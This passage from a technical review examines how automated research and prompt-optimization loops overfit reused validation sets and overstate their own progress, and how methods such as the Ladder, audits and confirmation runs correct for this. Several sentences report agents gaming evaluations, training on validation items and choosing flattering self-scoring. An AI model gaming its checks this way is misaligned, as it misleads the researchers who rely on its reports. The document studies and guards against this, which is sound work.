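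An analyst can overfit a holdout set by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst building a classifier from 10,000 attributes that had nothing to do with the labels. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training data and in 10,000 holdout examples, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the holdout examples and 50% on fresh ones.

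### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy limits what each submission can reveal. The Ladder takes a set of hidden labels and a margin η, and it stores the best loss so far, which starts at infinity. For each submission, it does the following:

1. Compute the submission's loss on the hidden labels.
2. If this loss is lower than the stored one by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, store it and report it.
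3. Otherwise, report the stored loss again.

With a suitable η, the reported loss stays within about (log(Kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true loss of the best submission so far, with high probability, no matter how the analyst uses the answers. The proof counts the possible histories of reported losses. A loss between 0 and 1 can improve by η only about 1/η times, so each history is a short list of when the improvements came and how large they were.

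The same counting shows how much hiding the scores from the agent helps. If an agent makes 700 edits, learns only which ones the loop kept, and the loop keeps at most 20, there are about 10^38 possible histories instead of 2^700 (about 10^211). On 10,000 items, the bound on the error falls from 16 points to 7.

Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't require choosing a margin. It compares the new submission with the stored best submission item by item and requires a lead of at least one standard error of the difference. In their simulations, a boosting attack adapted to this version gained no more than random classifiers would by luck. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams in a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, only a few of the top ten changed places.

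The Ladder's guarantee covers one stream of submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant holds many accounts, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same applies to a team of agents that share results but each have their own Ladder. Using a single Ladder for the whole team avoids the problem.

### The reusable holdout

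Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, uses an open data set, which the analyst can study freely, and a protected one. In a screening loop, the open set could be the selection set. The method also needs a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. For each model the analyst asks about, it does the following:

1. Compute the model's score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than T plus some random noise, report the open score.
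3. Otherwise, report the protected score with noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

When a model's scores on the open and protected sets agree, the analyst learns almost nothing about the protected set. When they disagree, the noise hides the influence of any single item, a property called differential privacy, so the analyst can't fit individual items. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the protected set, provided that few concern models that have overfitted the open set.

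In the experiment with useless attributes, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

### Why training teams seldom use them

Thresholdout and the Ladder are sensible rules at practical settings, but they come without a useful guarantee because their proofs require far more data than the methods seem to need in practice. If a team wants answers to 1,000 questions within 4 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the proof for Thresholdout requires about 108 million protected items. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used much looser settings. For the Ladder, the guaranteed error with 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels is about 22 points.

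Both methods also withhold information that engineers want. If two models differ in correctness on 10% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, the Ladder without a set margin doesn't report a lead of less than one percentage point, and many worthwhile changes are smaller than that. Someone also has to keep the evaluation data away from the researchers, which is awkward when the same people write the training and evaluation code. In pretraining, it is usually easier to set aside a few million more tokens for validation. Experience with research done by people has also given teams little reason to worry about reuse.

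### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers for almost a decade on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in 1,000. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the original collection and labeling as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

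The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new test sets, and the better models lost less accuracy. Each point of improvement on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one, and each point on ImageNet to 1.1. If overfitting to the old images had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder to classify. When they selected images that more human labelers had matched to the category, ImageNet accuracy rose by as much as 14 points, enough to cancel the drop. They could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Testing that would require new images drawn from exactly the same source as the old ones.

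Kaggle competitions come closer to this test. Contestants see a public ranking based on one part of the test data, and the organizers use another part only once, for the final ranking. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit, so these results are weaker evidence of what would happen with unlimited submissions.

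### Why similar models overfit less

One explanation is that researchers keep testing nearly the same model. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, both were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. When the test images happen to favor one model, they also favor a similar model, so testing the second adds little chance of getting a higher score by luck.

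Under the standard bound, 257,397 models with typical ImageNet accuracy can share a test set of 50,000 images with a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the measured similarity between models raises this number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million if some images are easy for every model and errors on the rest are independent, though the real models don't quite fit that assumption.

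These numbers are for models fixed in advance, but models from an adaptive search also tend to get the same images right. Mania and colleagues ran a program that searches for good network designs on CIFAR-10. Twenty of the designs it tried averaged 96.8% accuracy, and pairs of them were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if their errors were independent.

Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation. Researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

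### Recent tests of reuse

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalyzed earlier searches for good training settings. About 60% of them showed no overfitting to the validation data. In the rest, the overfitting was usually mild, but some searches ended with settings that generalized worse than the defaults.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of tuning on test data, which breaks a textbook rule. In each search, they drew 30 random settings, picked the best by validation score and the best by test score, and compared the two on the test data. Both methods picked the same settings in 48% of searches on CIFAR-10 but only 13% on MRPC, a set of about 4,000 sentence pairs.

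Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy on every benchmark. In 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the average increase was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and the four exceptions were all on MRPC. Rankings barely changed when every model had the same treatment. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that test-set tuning is fairly harmless if researchers report it openly and don't compare tuned models with untuned ones.

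That conclusion doesn't extend easily to an automated loop. Repeated runs average out noise but not a bias toward particular test items, so a bias half as large as the noise can still decide a comparison. The settings were also drawn at random, independently of earlier scores, so the study measured the slow √(log K / n) growth with only 30 candidates, not the effect of adaptive reuse.

### From human researchers to agents

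Agents mostly adjust the same learning rates, optimizers and layer designs that people do. In a loop like Karpathy's, each candidate also trains from scratch, so information about the selection set can reach the new model only through the recipe, and a short recipe can't hold much of it. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, used this idea to estimate overfitting from the length of the shortest description that would let an expert rebuild a model.

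Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran experiments with agents based on Anthropic's Claude. One agent's language-model recipe fit into a 16-token message, and fresh agents with no access to the validation data matched its performance from that message alone. In another experiment, agents learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, a one-bit version of the Ladder. On all eight tasks, they did at least as well as agents that saw full scores, so hiding the scores may barely reduce a loop's performance.

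But agents submit far more often than people do. The 200 teams in the photo-quality competition averaged about nine submissions each. Karpathy's agent made 700 edits in two days, which is as many as the submissions of nearly 80 of those teams combined. It also kept any improvement, however small, while the Ladder explanation depends on researchers ignoring small ones.

Item-level feedback is more dangerous than a total score. On 1,000 questions, a total score reveals at most 10 bits of information because it can take only 1,001 values, while a list of which answers were right can reveal 1,000 bits. In the coin-flip demonstration, an analyst with such a list would need only one submission to learn every label. Agents routinely read logs of failed examples to decide what to fix, and a fix may work only on those examples. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation items and told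 them to maximize the score by any means, the agents often overfitted by training on those items.

Edits that barely change the model's results produce less noise, but their true gains are also small. Suppose each of 1,000 useless edits changes whether the model is right on 2% of 10,000 items, with gains and losses equally likely. The difference from the incumbent then has a standard deviation of only 0.14 percentage points, but the top-scoring edit will still appear to gain nearly half a point. That error matters little when comparing two generations of image classifiers, but it is large for a loop used to find gains of a tenth of a point.

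Reporting several scores also weakens the Ladder's protection. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that a submission that sets no overall record may still be the best under some weighting of the tasks. As a result, many more submissions reveal something new. With a fixed number of tasks, the test set has to grow only like log K to keep the best scores accurate. Once the number of tasks is a large enough multiple of log K, the test set has to grow like √K in the worst case.

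Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions. Each submission sent every question to one of two models, chosen at random, and a final vote combined the submissions, much as in the coin-flip demonstration. On HELM Lite, a suite of language tasks, the attacker took an undeserved first place in 1% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new overall records. The rate was 99% when the leaderboard also showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development. An agent that sees all 22 scores behind CORE, the measure Karpathy used for his larger model, gets much more feedback than one that sees only the total.

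*Compiled Agency* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of reusing validation data from everything else an agent does. The experimenter pauses an agent's session and continues it in two copies, one with the old validation data and one with fresh data. Both copies then take the same hidden exam.

### Large validation texts and small benchmarks

The effect of reuse depends mainly on the size of the evaluation set. The table compares the two growth rates for 700 submissions. The rates leave out constant factors, so they show relative risk rather than expected error.

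| Evaluation set | Items | √(ln K / n) | √(K / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection set in *autoresearch* | 21 million tokens | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet validation images | 50,000 images | 1.1% | 12% |
| Small benchmark | 1,000 questions | 8% | 84% |

Suppose the losses of two similar models on the same token typically differ by half a nat. If the 21 million validation tokens were independent, the choice of tokens would give the difference between the models' scores a standard deviation of about 0.00004 bits per byte. Seed noise in the speedrun was about 0.0005, more than ten times as large. Neighboring tokens are related, which makes the sampling error larger, but even if it were several times larger, most of a winner's luck in such a loop would come from its training run.

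Neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout would detect that kind of luck, because a model from a lucky run also tends to score better on fresh text from the same source. The Ladder without a set margin would probably have accepted seed 137, since it requires a lead of only one standard error, which is tiny with 21 million tokens.

If the agent has fitted a recipe to the 1,000 questions in a benchmark, the recipe can keep its advantage on those questions with every new seed. So the team also needs questions that weren't used for any earlier decision.

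## How much automated loops overstate their own progress

Researchers can directly measure how much a loop overstates its progress by scoring its results again on a large held-out set that the loop never uses. Litao Hu of Meta and Yutong Tang of Microsoft did this most thoroughly in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (October 2026). Their loops rewrite prompts without training a model, so some of their results carry over to training recipes better than others. Four other studies come closer to training but measure the overstatement less directly.

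### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

In the main experiments, a small language model (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters) revises its own instruction for a task. The tasks are sorting questions into 50 types (the TREC data set), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Each run starts from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question."

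In each generation, the model receives the current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop scores all four on the same selection set, which is fixed for all 20 generations, and the best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. This is Karpathy's keep-if-better rule with four candidates at a time. Hu and Tang call it greedy acceptance.

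In some runs, every candidate was also scored on 600 held-out items, which shows how often a rewrite really helped. On TREC, at least three quarters of the first-generation candidates were real improvements. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of candidates improved on their incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average effect was a loss of 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points. These figures changed little when a larger model wrote the new versions.

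With such candidates, the best one's lead on a small selection set is mostly luck. When Hu and Tang picked the best candidate in each generation using 16 items, its true lead over the average of the other candidates was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. The selection formula predicted this share with an average error of 6 percentage points.

### The pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang then recorded their hypotheses and design in a dated plan before running the main study. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the study began, when 16 of the 336 runs were complete. For each of the plan's four combinations of model and task, they tested nine versions of the loop with eight seeds each. The versions differed in the acceptance rule and the size of the selection set. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool of items, so a larger selection set improved only the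 evaluation.

The table gives the true gain and the inflation (selection-set score minus held-out accuracy) under greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | Inflation, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
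| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and just missed significance in the fourth, Banking77 (p = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 items, the score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell slightly.

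A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but to no detectable improvement on GSM8K. No version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points on GSM8K, so there were only small gains for a better evaluation to pick out.

In earlier trial runs with three seeds, greedy loops on Banking77 lost an average of 5.4 points of true accuracy. That result did not hold up with eight new seeds, where the loss was 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7. ZayxShawn had also seen a small model lose accuracy under keep-if-better when no large improvement was available. A loop that mostly accepts lucky changes can evidently lose accuracy, but its accuracy may also stay about the same.

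### Lock-in

Reusing the selection set can lock in a lucky incumbent. If the incumbent got three extra items out of 16 right by chance, its score stays about 19 percentage points too high, and a new candidate has to overcome that advantage unless it also gets lucky on the same items.

Luck inflates the incumbent's score quickly at first, and the inflation then levels off. With 16 items, inflation relative to the starting instruction averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten. Changes accepted in the first generation overstated their gain by an average of 9.1 points, close to the 9.0 that the selection model predicted. Later changes had to beat an incumbent chosen on the same items, and they overstated their gain by only 5.2 points. The model would have predicted 9.7 if the items had not been reused.

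It is harder to show that lock-in does any harm. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20. The share that beat it on the held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%, which suggests that the loop missed many improvements. But most of those late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, and some may not have been real. The share with larger held-out gains fell from 32% to 2.3%, about as steeply as the share that beat the incumbent on the selection set.

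Drawing new selection items in every generation stops the incumbent from carrying a lucky score forward. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting with three seeds. With new items, the loop accepted 33 changes, 39% of them harmful, compared with 16 changes, 25% of them harmful, when it reused the same items. Its true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The experiment was small, and the runs with new items also had fewer usable candidates, but the result makes sense. When most candidates do harm, an inflated incumbent score works like the acceptance threshold that the selection model implies a loop should use.

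### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

The pre-registered study compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. A significance test accepted the best candidate only if it beat the incumbent at the 5% level. A Bayes rule accepted a candidate only if its expected true gain, calculated using pilot runs, was positive. Select-then-confirm chose a winner on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half.

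For single decisions on fresh items, the stricter rule did better. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayes rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. The changes it accepted were harmful about as often as those the greedy rule accepted, nearly 60% of the time.

The advantage disappeared over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayes rule ended an average of 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was significant, but the 95% interval for the Bayes rule, −4.3 to 0.1, nearly excludes a benefit. The significance test ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model on TREC and 12.3 points below with the larger one.

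Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause, but their data suggest several. One is that the significance test had too little data. On 16 items, a candidate passes at the 5% level only if it gets at least five more items right than the incumbent, and it needs a larger lead if it also gets some wrong that the incumbent had right. Across eight runs of the larger model on TREC, the test accepted one change in total, while greedy acceptance accepted 19, of which only three did harm. Select-then-confirm has a similar weakness because it makes each of its two comparisons on eight items.

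Rejecting a good change also does more harm in a loop than in a single decision, because every later rewrite then starts from a worse instruction. The Bayes rule does not account for this added harm, and it also depends on its pilot data. On GSM8K, where the pilot was a single run, the rule accepted 15 changes, nine of them harmful, and ended 5.7 points below greedy acceptance.

Lock-in may also explain part of the result. If an incumbent's lucky score already keeps out most harmful changes, adding a second threshold will mainly exclude good ones.

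All three rules only reinterpreted scores from the same small set of items, so the result is weak evidence about checks that collect new data, such as training a candidate again with fresh seeds.

### Better starting points and two prompt optimizers

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, but most training recipes given to an agent are already good. Hu and Tang therefore started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from the final instruction of one of its own earlier runs. With 16 selection items, the loops reported average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the true changes were −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 items, the loops reported gains of 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the true gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These averages cover eight seeds, four of which Hu and Tang added after seeing the results of the first four.

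They found the same problem in two widely used programs for improving prompts. GEPA keeps a growing pool of prompts, has a language model revise them in response to failures, and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 first proposes a fixed set of instructions, then searches for the best among them. The table compares the gain in validation score with the held-out gain, in percentage points, averaged over five seeds. GEPA's gains are measured after 1,000 scored answers.

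| Program and task | Reported gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA overstated its gains more when it searched longer. After 2,250 scored answers, its 16-item validation scores overstated the gain on TREC by 26.5 points. When it started from its own best earlier prompt, it reported gains of 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. GEPA's published gains were measured on separate test sets, so they do not have this bias.

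GEPA's true gains were no better with 256 validation items than with 16. A smaller validation set requires fewer scored answers per candidate, so after 2,250 scored answers GEPA had a pool of 91 prompts with 16 items, compared with nine with 256. The larger pool apparently made up for the less accurate selection. MIPROv2 had essentially the same instructions to choose from in both cases, so more items could help only by making the scores more accurate, and on TREC its true gain doubled with 256 items. A noisy score from a small validation set can therefore be a sensible way to search even when it is a very poor estimate of the progress made.

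### A 64-item audit

To correct the final figure, Hu and Tang scored only two instructions, the starting one and the incumbent after 19 generations, on 64 items the loop had never used. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 selection items uses on its candidates.

Over 151 such runs, the loop overstated its gain by 10.8 points on average, and its typical error (root mean square) was 15.5 points. The audit removed the bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. Shrinking each accepted gain with the selection formula took no extra evaluations and removed nearly all the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. Shrinkage can't detect the luck an incumbent has built up on a reused set.

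An error of 5.7 points is nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points in those runs. A small audit can also be less accurate than the loop's own figure if the loop has a good selection set. With 256 selection items, the loop's figure was 1.8 points too high on average, but its typical error was 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a 64-item audit of the same runs. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points takes a few hundred unused items.

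### From prompts to training recipes

A prompt has no training seed, so it gets the same score on the same items every time, apart from small differences in how the hardware batches its calculations. The luck in these loops therefore comes almost entirely from which items are in the selection set, but in *autoresearch* most of it probably comes from the training run.

For a training recipe, going from 16 items to 256 is therefore equivalent to training each candidate 16 times, which takes 16 times as much compute. An audit also takes more compute, because someone has to retrain both the original recipe and the final one with new seeds.

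Lock-in may well be stronger in training loops than in prompt loops, because a newly trained model shares much less of the incumbent's luck than a rewritten prompt, which often gets the same items right as the prompt it came from. The share of candidates that help could also be very different for training recipes, since it depends on how good the recipe already is and how well the agent chooses its edits.

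### A search that trains small models

In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own program, Orcetra, which looks for a good model for a table of data. It trains statistical models, such as random forests, with randomly chosen settings and uses no language model. On 513 data sets with a limit of 60 seconds each, Orcetra had beaten two established programs, FLAML and AutoGluon, 57.1% of the time. But it had scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best score, while the other two programs used the test data only once.

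In a corrected rerun, Zhang and Zhao used separate validation data to choose the model and recorded what Orcetra would have reported under the old rule. After up to 80 candidates, the old rule overstated accuracy on classification tasks by an average of 0.27 percentage points. The usual upper bound was 1.30 points, calculated as the standard error of one test score multiplied by √(2 ln K), where K is the number of candidates.

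The bound is too high mainly because all the candidates are scored on the same test rows and, as with the ImageNet classifiers, much of the luck in their scores is shared. The bound also measures the winner's advantage over an average candidate, whereas Zhang and Zhao compared the winner with the candidate that validation data would have chosen. On two thirds of the data sets, selecting on test data and selecting on validation data produced equally good models and the overstatement was zero, but on one data set it was 3.25 points.

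Orcetra's typical lead over the better of its two rivals was only 0.10 points, so even a small bias could decide which one won. Changing the selection rule alone lowered Orcetra's share of wins from 37.5% to 32.7% on 104 data sets. Overrunning the time limit mattered more. Orcetra checked the clock only between candidates, and it typically took 120 seconds instead of 60. When Zhang and Zhao fixed both problems, its share of wins on 143 data sets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it was no longer significantly better than either rival.

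### A loop that edits training code

In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most like Karpathy's. They adapted *autoresearch* to four tasks. In one, an agent edits the training code of a 124-million-parameter language model, and each candidate trains for five minutes. The loop keeps edits that lower the loss on validation text from the same source as the training text. Every ten edits, He and colleagues also scored the best recipe so far on an audit set of different text, which the agent never saw.

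After 300 edits, the in-loop loss had fallen by 0.142 nats per token and the loss on the audit text had fallen by 0.058, or 41% as much. On the other three tasks (two kinds of fine-tuning and one of prompt writing), between 38% and 49% of the in-loop gain carried over.

Late in the search, the agent mostly made tiny adjustments. By edit 200 on the language-model task, 74% of accepted edits changed the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer settings, such as lengthening the warmup from 200 steps to 220. Many of these edits lowered the in-loop loss while the audit scores stayed flat. When He and colleagues extended one fine-tuning run to 1,000 edits, the share of the gain that carried over fell from 46% to 31%.

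A gain might carry over poorly just because the audit uses different text. To test this, He and colleagues used 12 changes already known to work, such as a better activation function, and found that on average 93% of their in-loop gain carried over. This is encouraging, but these changes are well known because they have worked in many settings, so they may carry over better than other changes.

A second control drew edits at random from a fixed list that the language model had written at the start, so no proposal depended on earlier scores. Comparing the agent with this random search shows that nearly all of what the agent gained by learning from its scores appeared only in the in-loop measure. On the language-model task, random search lowered the in-loop loss by only 0.073 nats, about half as much as the adaptive agent, but 78% of that reduction carried over to the audit. Its audited gain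 was 0.057 nats, almost the same as the agent's 0.058. On the other three tasks, the agent led random search by 4 to 6 percentage points in the loop but by less than one in the audit.

Seed noise is an unlikely explanation for a shortfall of 0.084 nats. The luckiest of 300 runs is typically about 2.9 standard deviations better than average, so the standard deviation between runs would have to be at least 0.03 nats, 20 times what djdumpling measured in the speedrun. More likely, many edits really improved results on the in-loop text but didn't help much elsewhere. But 20 extra warmup steps seem unlikely to help with one kind of English text and not another, so some of the late edits were probably noise. Retraining the final recipe with fresh seeds and scoring it on new text from the original source would separate the two explanations.

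He and colleagues also changed the loop to favor neglected kinds of edit, reject near-repeats, and undo recent edits when the gap between the in-loop score and the audit score grew too wide. On the language-model task, the in-loop gain stayed almost the same, but the share of it that carried over rose from 41% to 78%. On a third text that no part of the loop had used, that share rose from 39% to 73%.

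### Long searches that stop improving

Earlier studies found that agents in machine-learning contests do worse if they search for too long, and attributed this to overfitting to the validation data. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at Meta in *AIRA2*, running agents on 30 past Kaggle competitions for up to 72 hours.

When each agent chose its own validation data and reported its own score, the agents outranked an average of 56.8% of the human entries after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, so two more days of searching did not improve their average result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then fixed the validation data in advance, hid the answers and had a separate program do the scoring. With these changes, the agents outranked an average of 71.8% of the human entries after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72.

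When the final entry was picked by its score on the fixed validation data, results on the test data kept improving as the search went on. Picking it with a second, unused set of data was only slightly better. If the agents had been overfitting to the validation data, the test results should have become steadily worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation had caused the earlier decline, but add that real overfitting could still appear in longer searches.

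The experiment is strong evidence against overfitting but weaker evidence for random noise, because the new procedure also fixed two other problems. It stopped agents from choosing flattering ways to score themselves, and it kept out faulty scoring code, which in one case had given a perfect score regardless of the data. Either problem could mislead a search even without random noise.

### Progress in a model that never changed

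A loop can also seem to make progress when nothing has changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds and ran the same tests on an untrained copy, so any progress the copy appeared to make was measurement error.

Some studies of self-training count the problems a model can solve after training but could not solve before. Xu and colleagues gave the untrained model 128 attempts at each of 60 competition math problems, and it never solved 25 of them. When they repeated the test, it solved seven of the 25, so by this measure 28% of the unsolved problems had become solvable without any training. The model solved each of the seven only once in 128 attempts.

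Requiring two correct answers instead of one brought the count down to zero in a single comparison. But over 110 comparisons between tests of the untrained model, the rate was 5.8%, slightly more than the 4.8% measured for one of the self-trained models. A study that had checked its control only once would have reported that 4.8% as a real gain.

Xu and colleagues then pooled 11 tests of the untrained model into one baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem. The untrained model solved 22 of the problems five times or fewer. Self-training detectably improved results on at most two of these, while training on answers from a stronger model improved results on eight to 11. The overall results of self-training also depended on the seed. One method changed accuracy on the competition problems by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three runs, so a researcher who had run only the first seed would have reported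 a clear success.

### What explains the differences in size

In every study, the scores from inside the search made its progress look better than it was, though most of the studies also found some real progress. The overstatement ranged from about a quarter of a point to more than 20 points.

Most of that range comes from differences in the precision of a single score. An accuracy measured on 16 items has a standard error of about 12 points, and the overstatement there was 13 to 20 points. On 256 items the standard error is about 3 points, and the overstatement was 1 to 5. On the 6,000 rows of a typical test set in Zhang and Zhao's study, the standard error is about half a point, and the overstatement was 0.27. Measured in standard errors, the overstatements are much closer together, at between 0.3 and 1.6. The number of candidates can't explain the differences, because Hu and Tang's loops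 tried about 80 and Zhang and Zhao's largest figure is also for 80. The overstatement probably also depends on how much the candidates differ in which items they get right. Rewriting a prompt changes many answers, while two good models for the same table mostly agree, so chance creates larger differences between the prompts' scores, and choosing the highest overstates progress more.

The shortfall that He and colleagues found can't be placed on this scale, because they compared the loop's score with results on different text and tasks.

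## Designing confirmation runs

The surest way to correct an overstated gain is to collect new data. For a training change, this means a confirmation run, in which the researcher retrains the selected candidate with seeds or data that were not used to select it.

### Why a fresh run removes the bias

The noise in a new run had no influence on which candidate won, so it averages zero. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, the winner measured 0.0036 bits per byte better than the incumbent, while its true gain averaged 0.0007. The gain measured in a fresh run would also average 0.0007. But a single run is imprecise, and about a quarter of the time it would make the winner look worse than the incumbent.

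Selecting again using the new scores brings the bias back. Suppose the agent reruns the top 20 of the 1,000 candidates once each and reports the best of the 20 fresh scores. That score averages about 0.0026, while the candidate's true gain averages about 0.0009. With four fresh runs of each candidate, the figures are 0.0018 and 0.0011. Choosing by the fresh scores finds a better recipe, but the agent has to run that recipe once more before reporting its gain.

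Repeating a confirmation until it succeeds also brings the bias back. A useless change passes a 5% test one time in 20, but it passes 23% of the time if the agent may try five times and keep the best attempt, and more than half the time with 14 attempts. The researcher should therefore fix the number of confirmation runs in advance and average all their results.

### Screening cheaply, then confirming

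Confirmation runs also make a strict standard practical, because only the candidates that pass screening need them. In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 candidates truly help, each by 1.645 standard errors of a single comparison. Screening each candidate once at the 5% level passes 100 real improvements and 490 useless changes, which raises the share of candidates that truly help from 2% to 17% before confirmation begins.

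The agent then gives each of the 590 survivors four fresh runs, so the effect of a real change is 3.29 standard errors. The threshold for the 1% test is 2.33 standard errors, which a real change passes 83% of the time. The agent accepts 83 real changes and about five useless ones, using 10,000 + 4 × 590 = 12,360 runs in total.

| Design | Runs | Real changes accepted | Useless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
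| One run each, 5% test | 10,000 | 100 | 490 |
| Screen at 5%, confirm at 1% | 12,360 | 83 | 5 |
| Screen at 20%, confirm at 0.25% | about 18,500 | 108 | 5 |
| Four runs each, 0.05% test | 40,000 | 100 | 5 |

Giving every candidate four runs would take 40,000 runs, more than three times as many as screening at 5% and then confirming the changes that pass. With a threshold strict enough to let through only five useless changes, this design would find 100 real ones. The 5% screen loses half the real changes before they reach confirmation. Loosening the screen to 20% and tightening the confirmation test finds more real changes than the 40,000-run design, with less than half the runs. The screen should be lenient when confirmation takes little compute compared with screening.

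These numbers assume that the errors in the two stages are independent. If the agent compares candidates with the same incumbent run in both stages, and that run did unusually badly by chance, many useless changes will pass twice. The incumbent therefore needs fresh runs in the second stage too.

The measured effects of accepted changes are still slightly too high, because a change has to pass the confirmation test to be accepted. When a real change passes screening, the screening runs overstate its effect by 49% on average. When it also passes confirmation, the confirmation runs overstate its effect by only 9%. The prompt-writing loops that chose a winner on half their items and confirmed it on the other half gained nothing from doing so, but they split a small set of items instead of adding new ones.

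### Breadth or replication

Successive halving extends the same idea to many stages. As *Hyperband* (2016) describes it, the method divides a budget equally among the candidates, throws out the worse half, and repeats with the rest until one remains. Each survivor gets twice the budget in the next round.

The method can also keep a third of the candidates in each round and triple the budget for each one kept. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) illustrates this with 81 candidates. All 81 get one unit of budget each, the best 27 get three each, the best nine get nine each, the best three get 27 each, and the last one gets 81. Each of the five rounds uses 81 units, for a total of 405. Giving all 81 candidates the full 81 units would take 6,561.

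In the usual form of the method, a unit is a stretch of training time, and the method may eliminate a change too early because it starts slowly. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate decays, so a comparison halfway through training can pick the wrong optimizer. When noise is the main problem, a unit can instead be one complete screening run with a new seed, so that later rounds average over more seeds.

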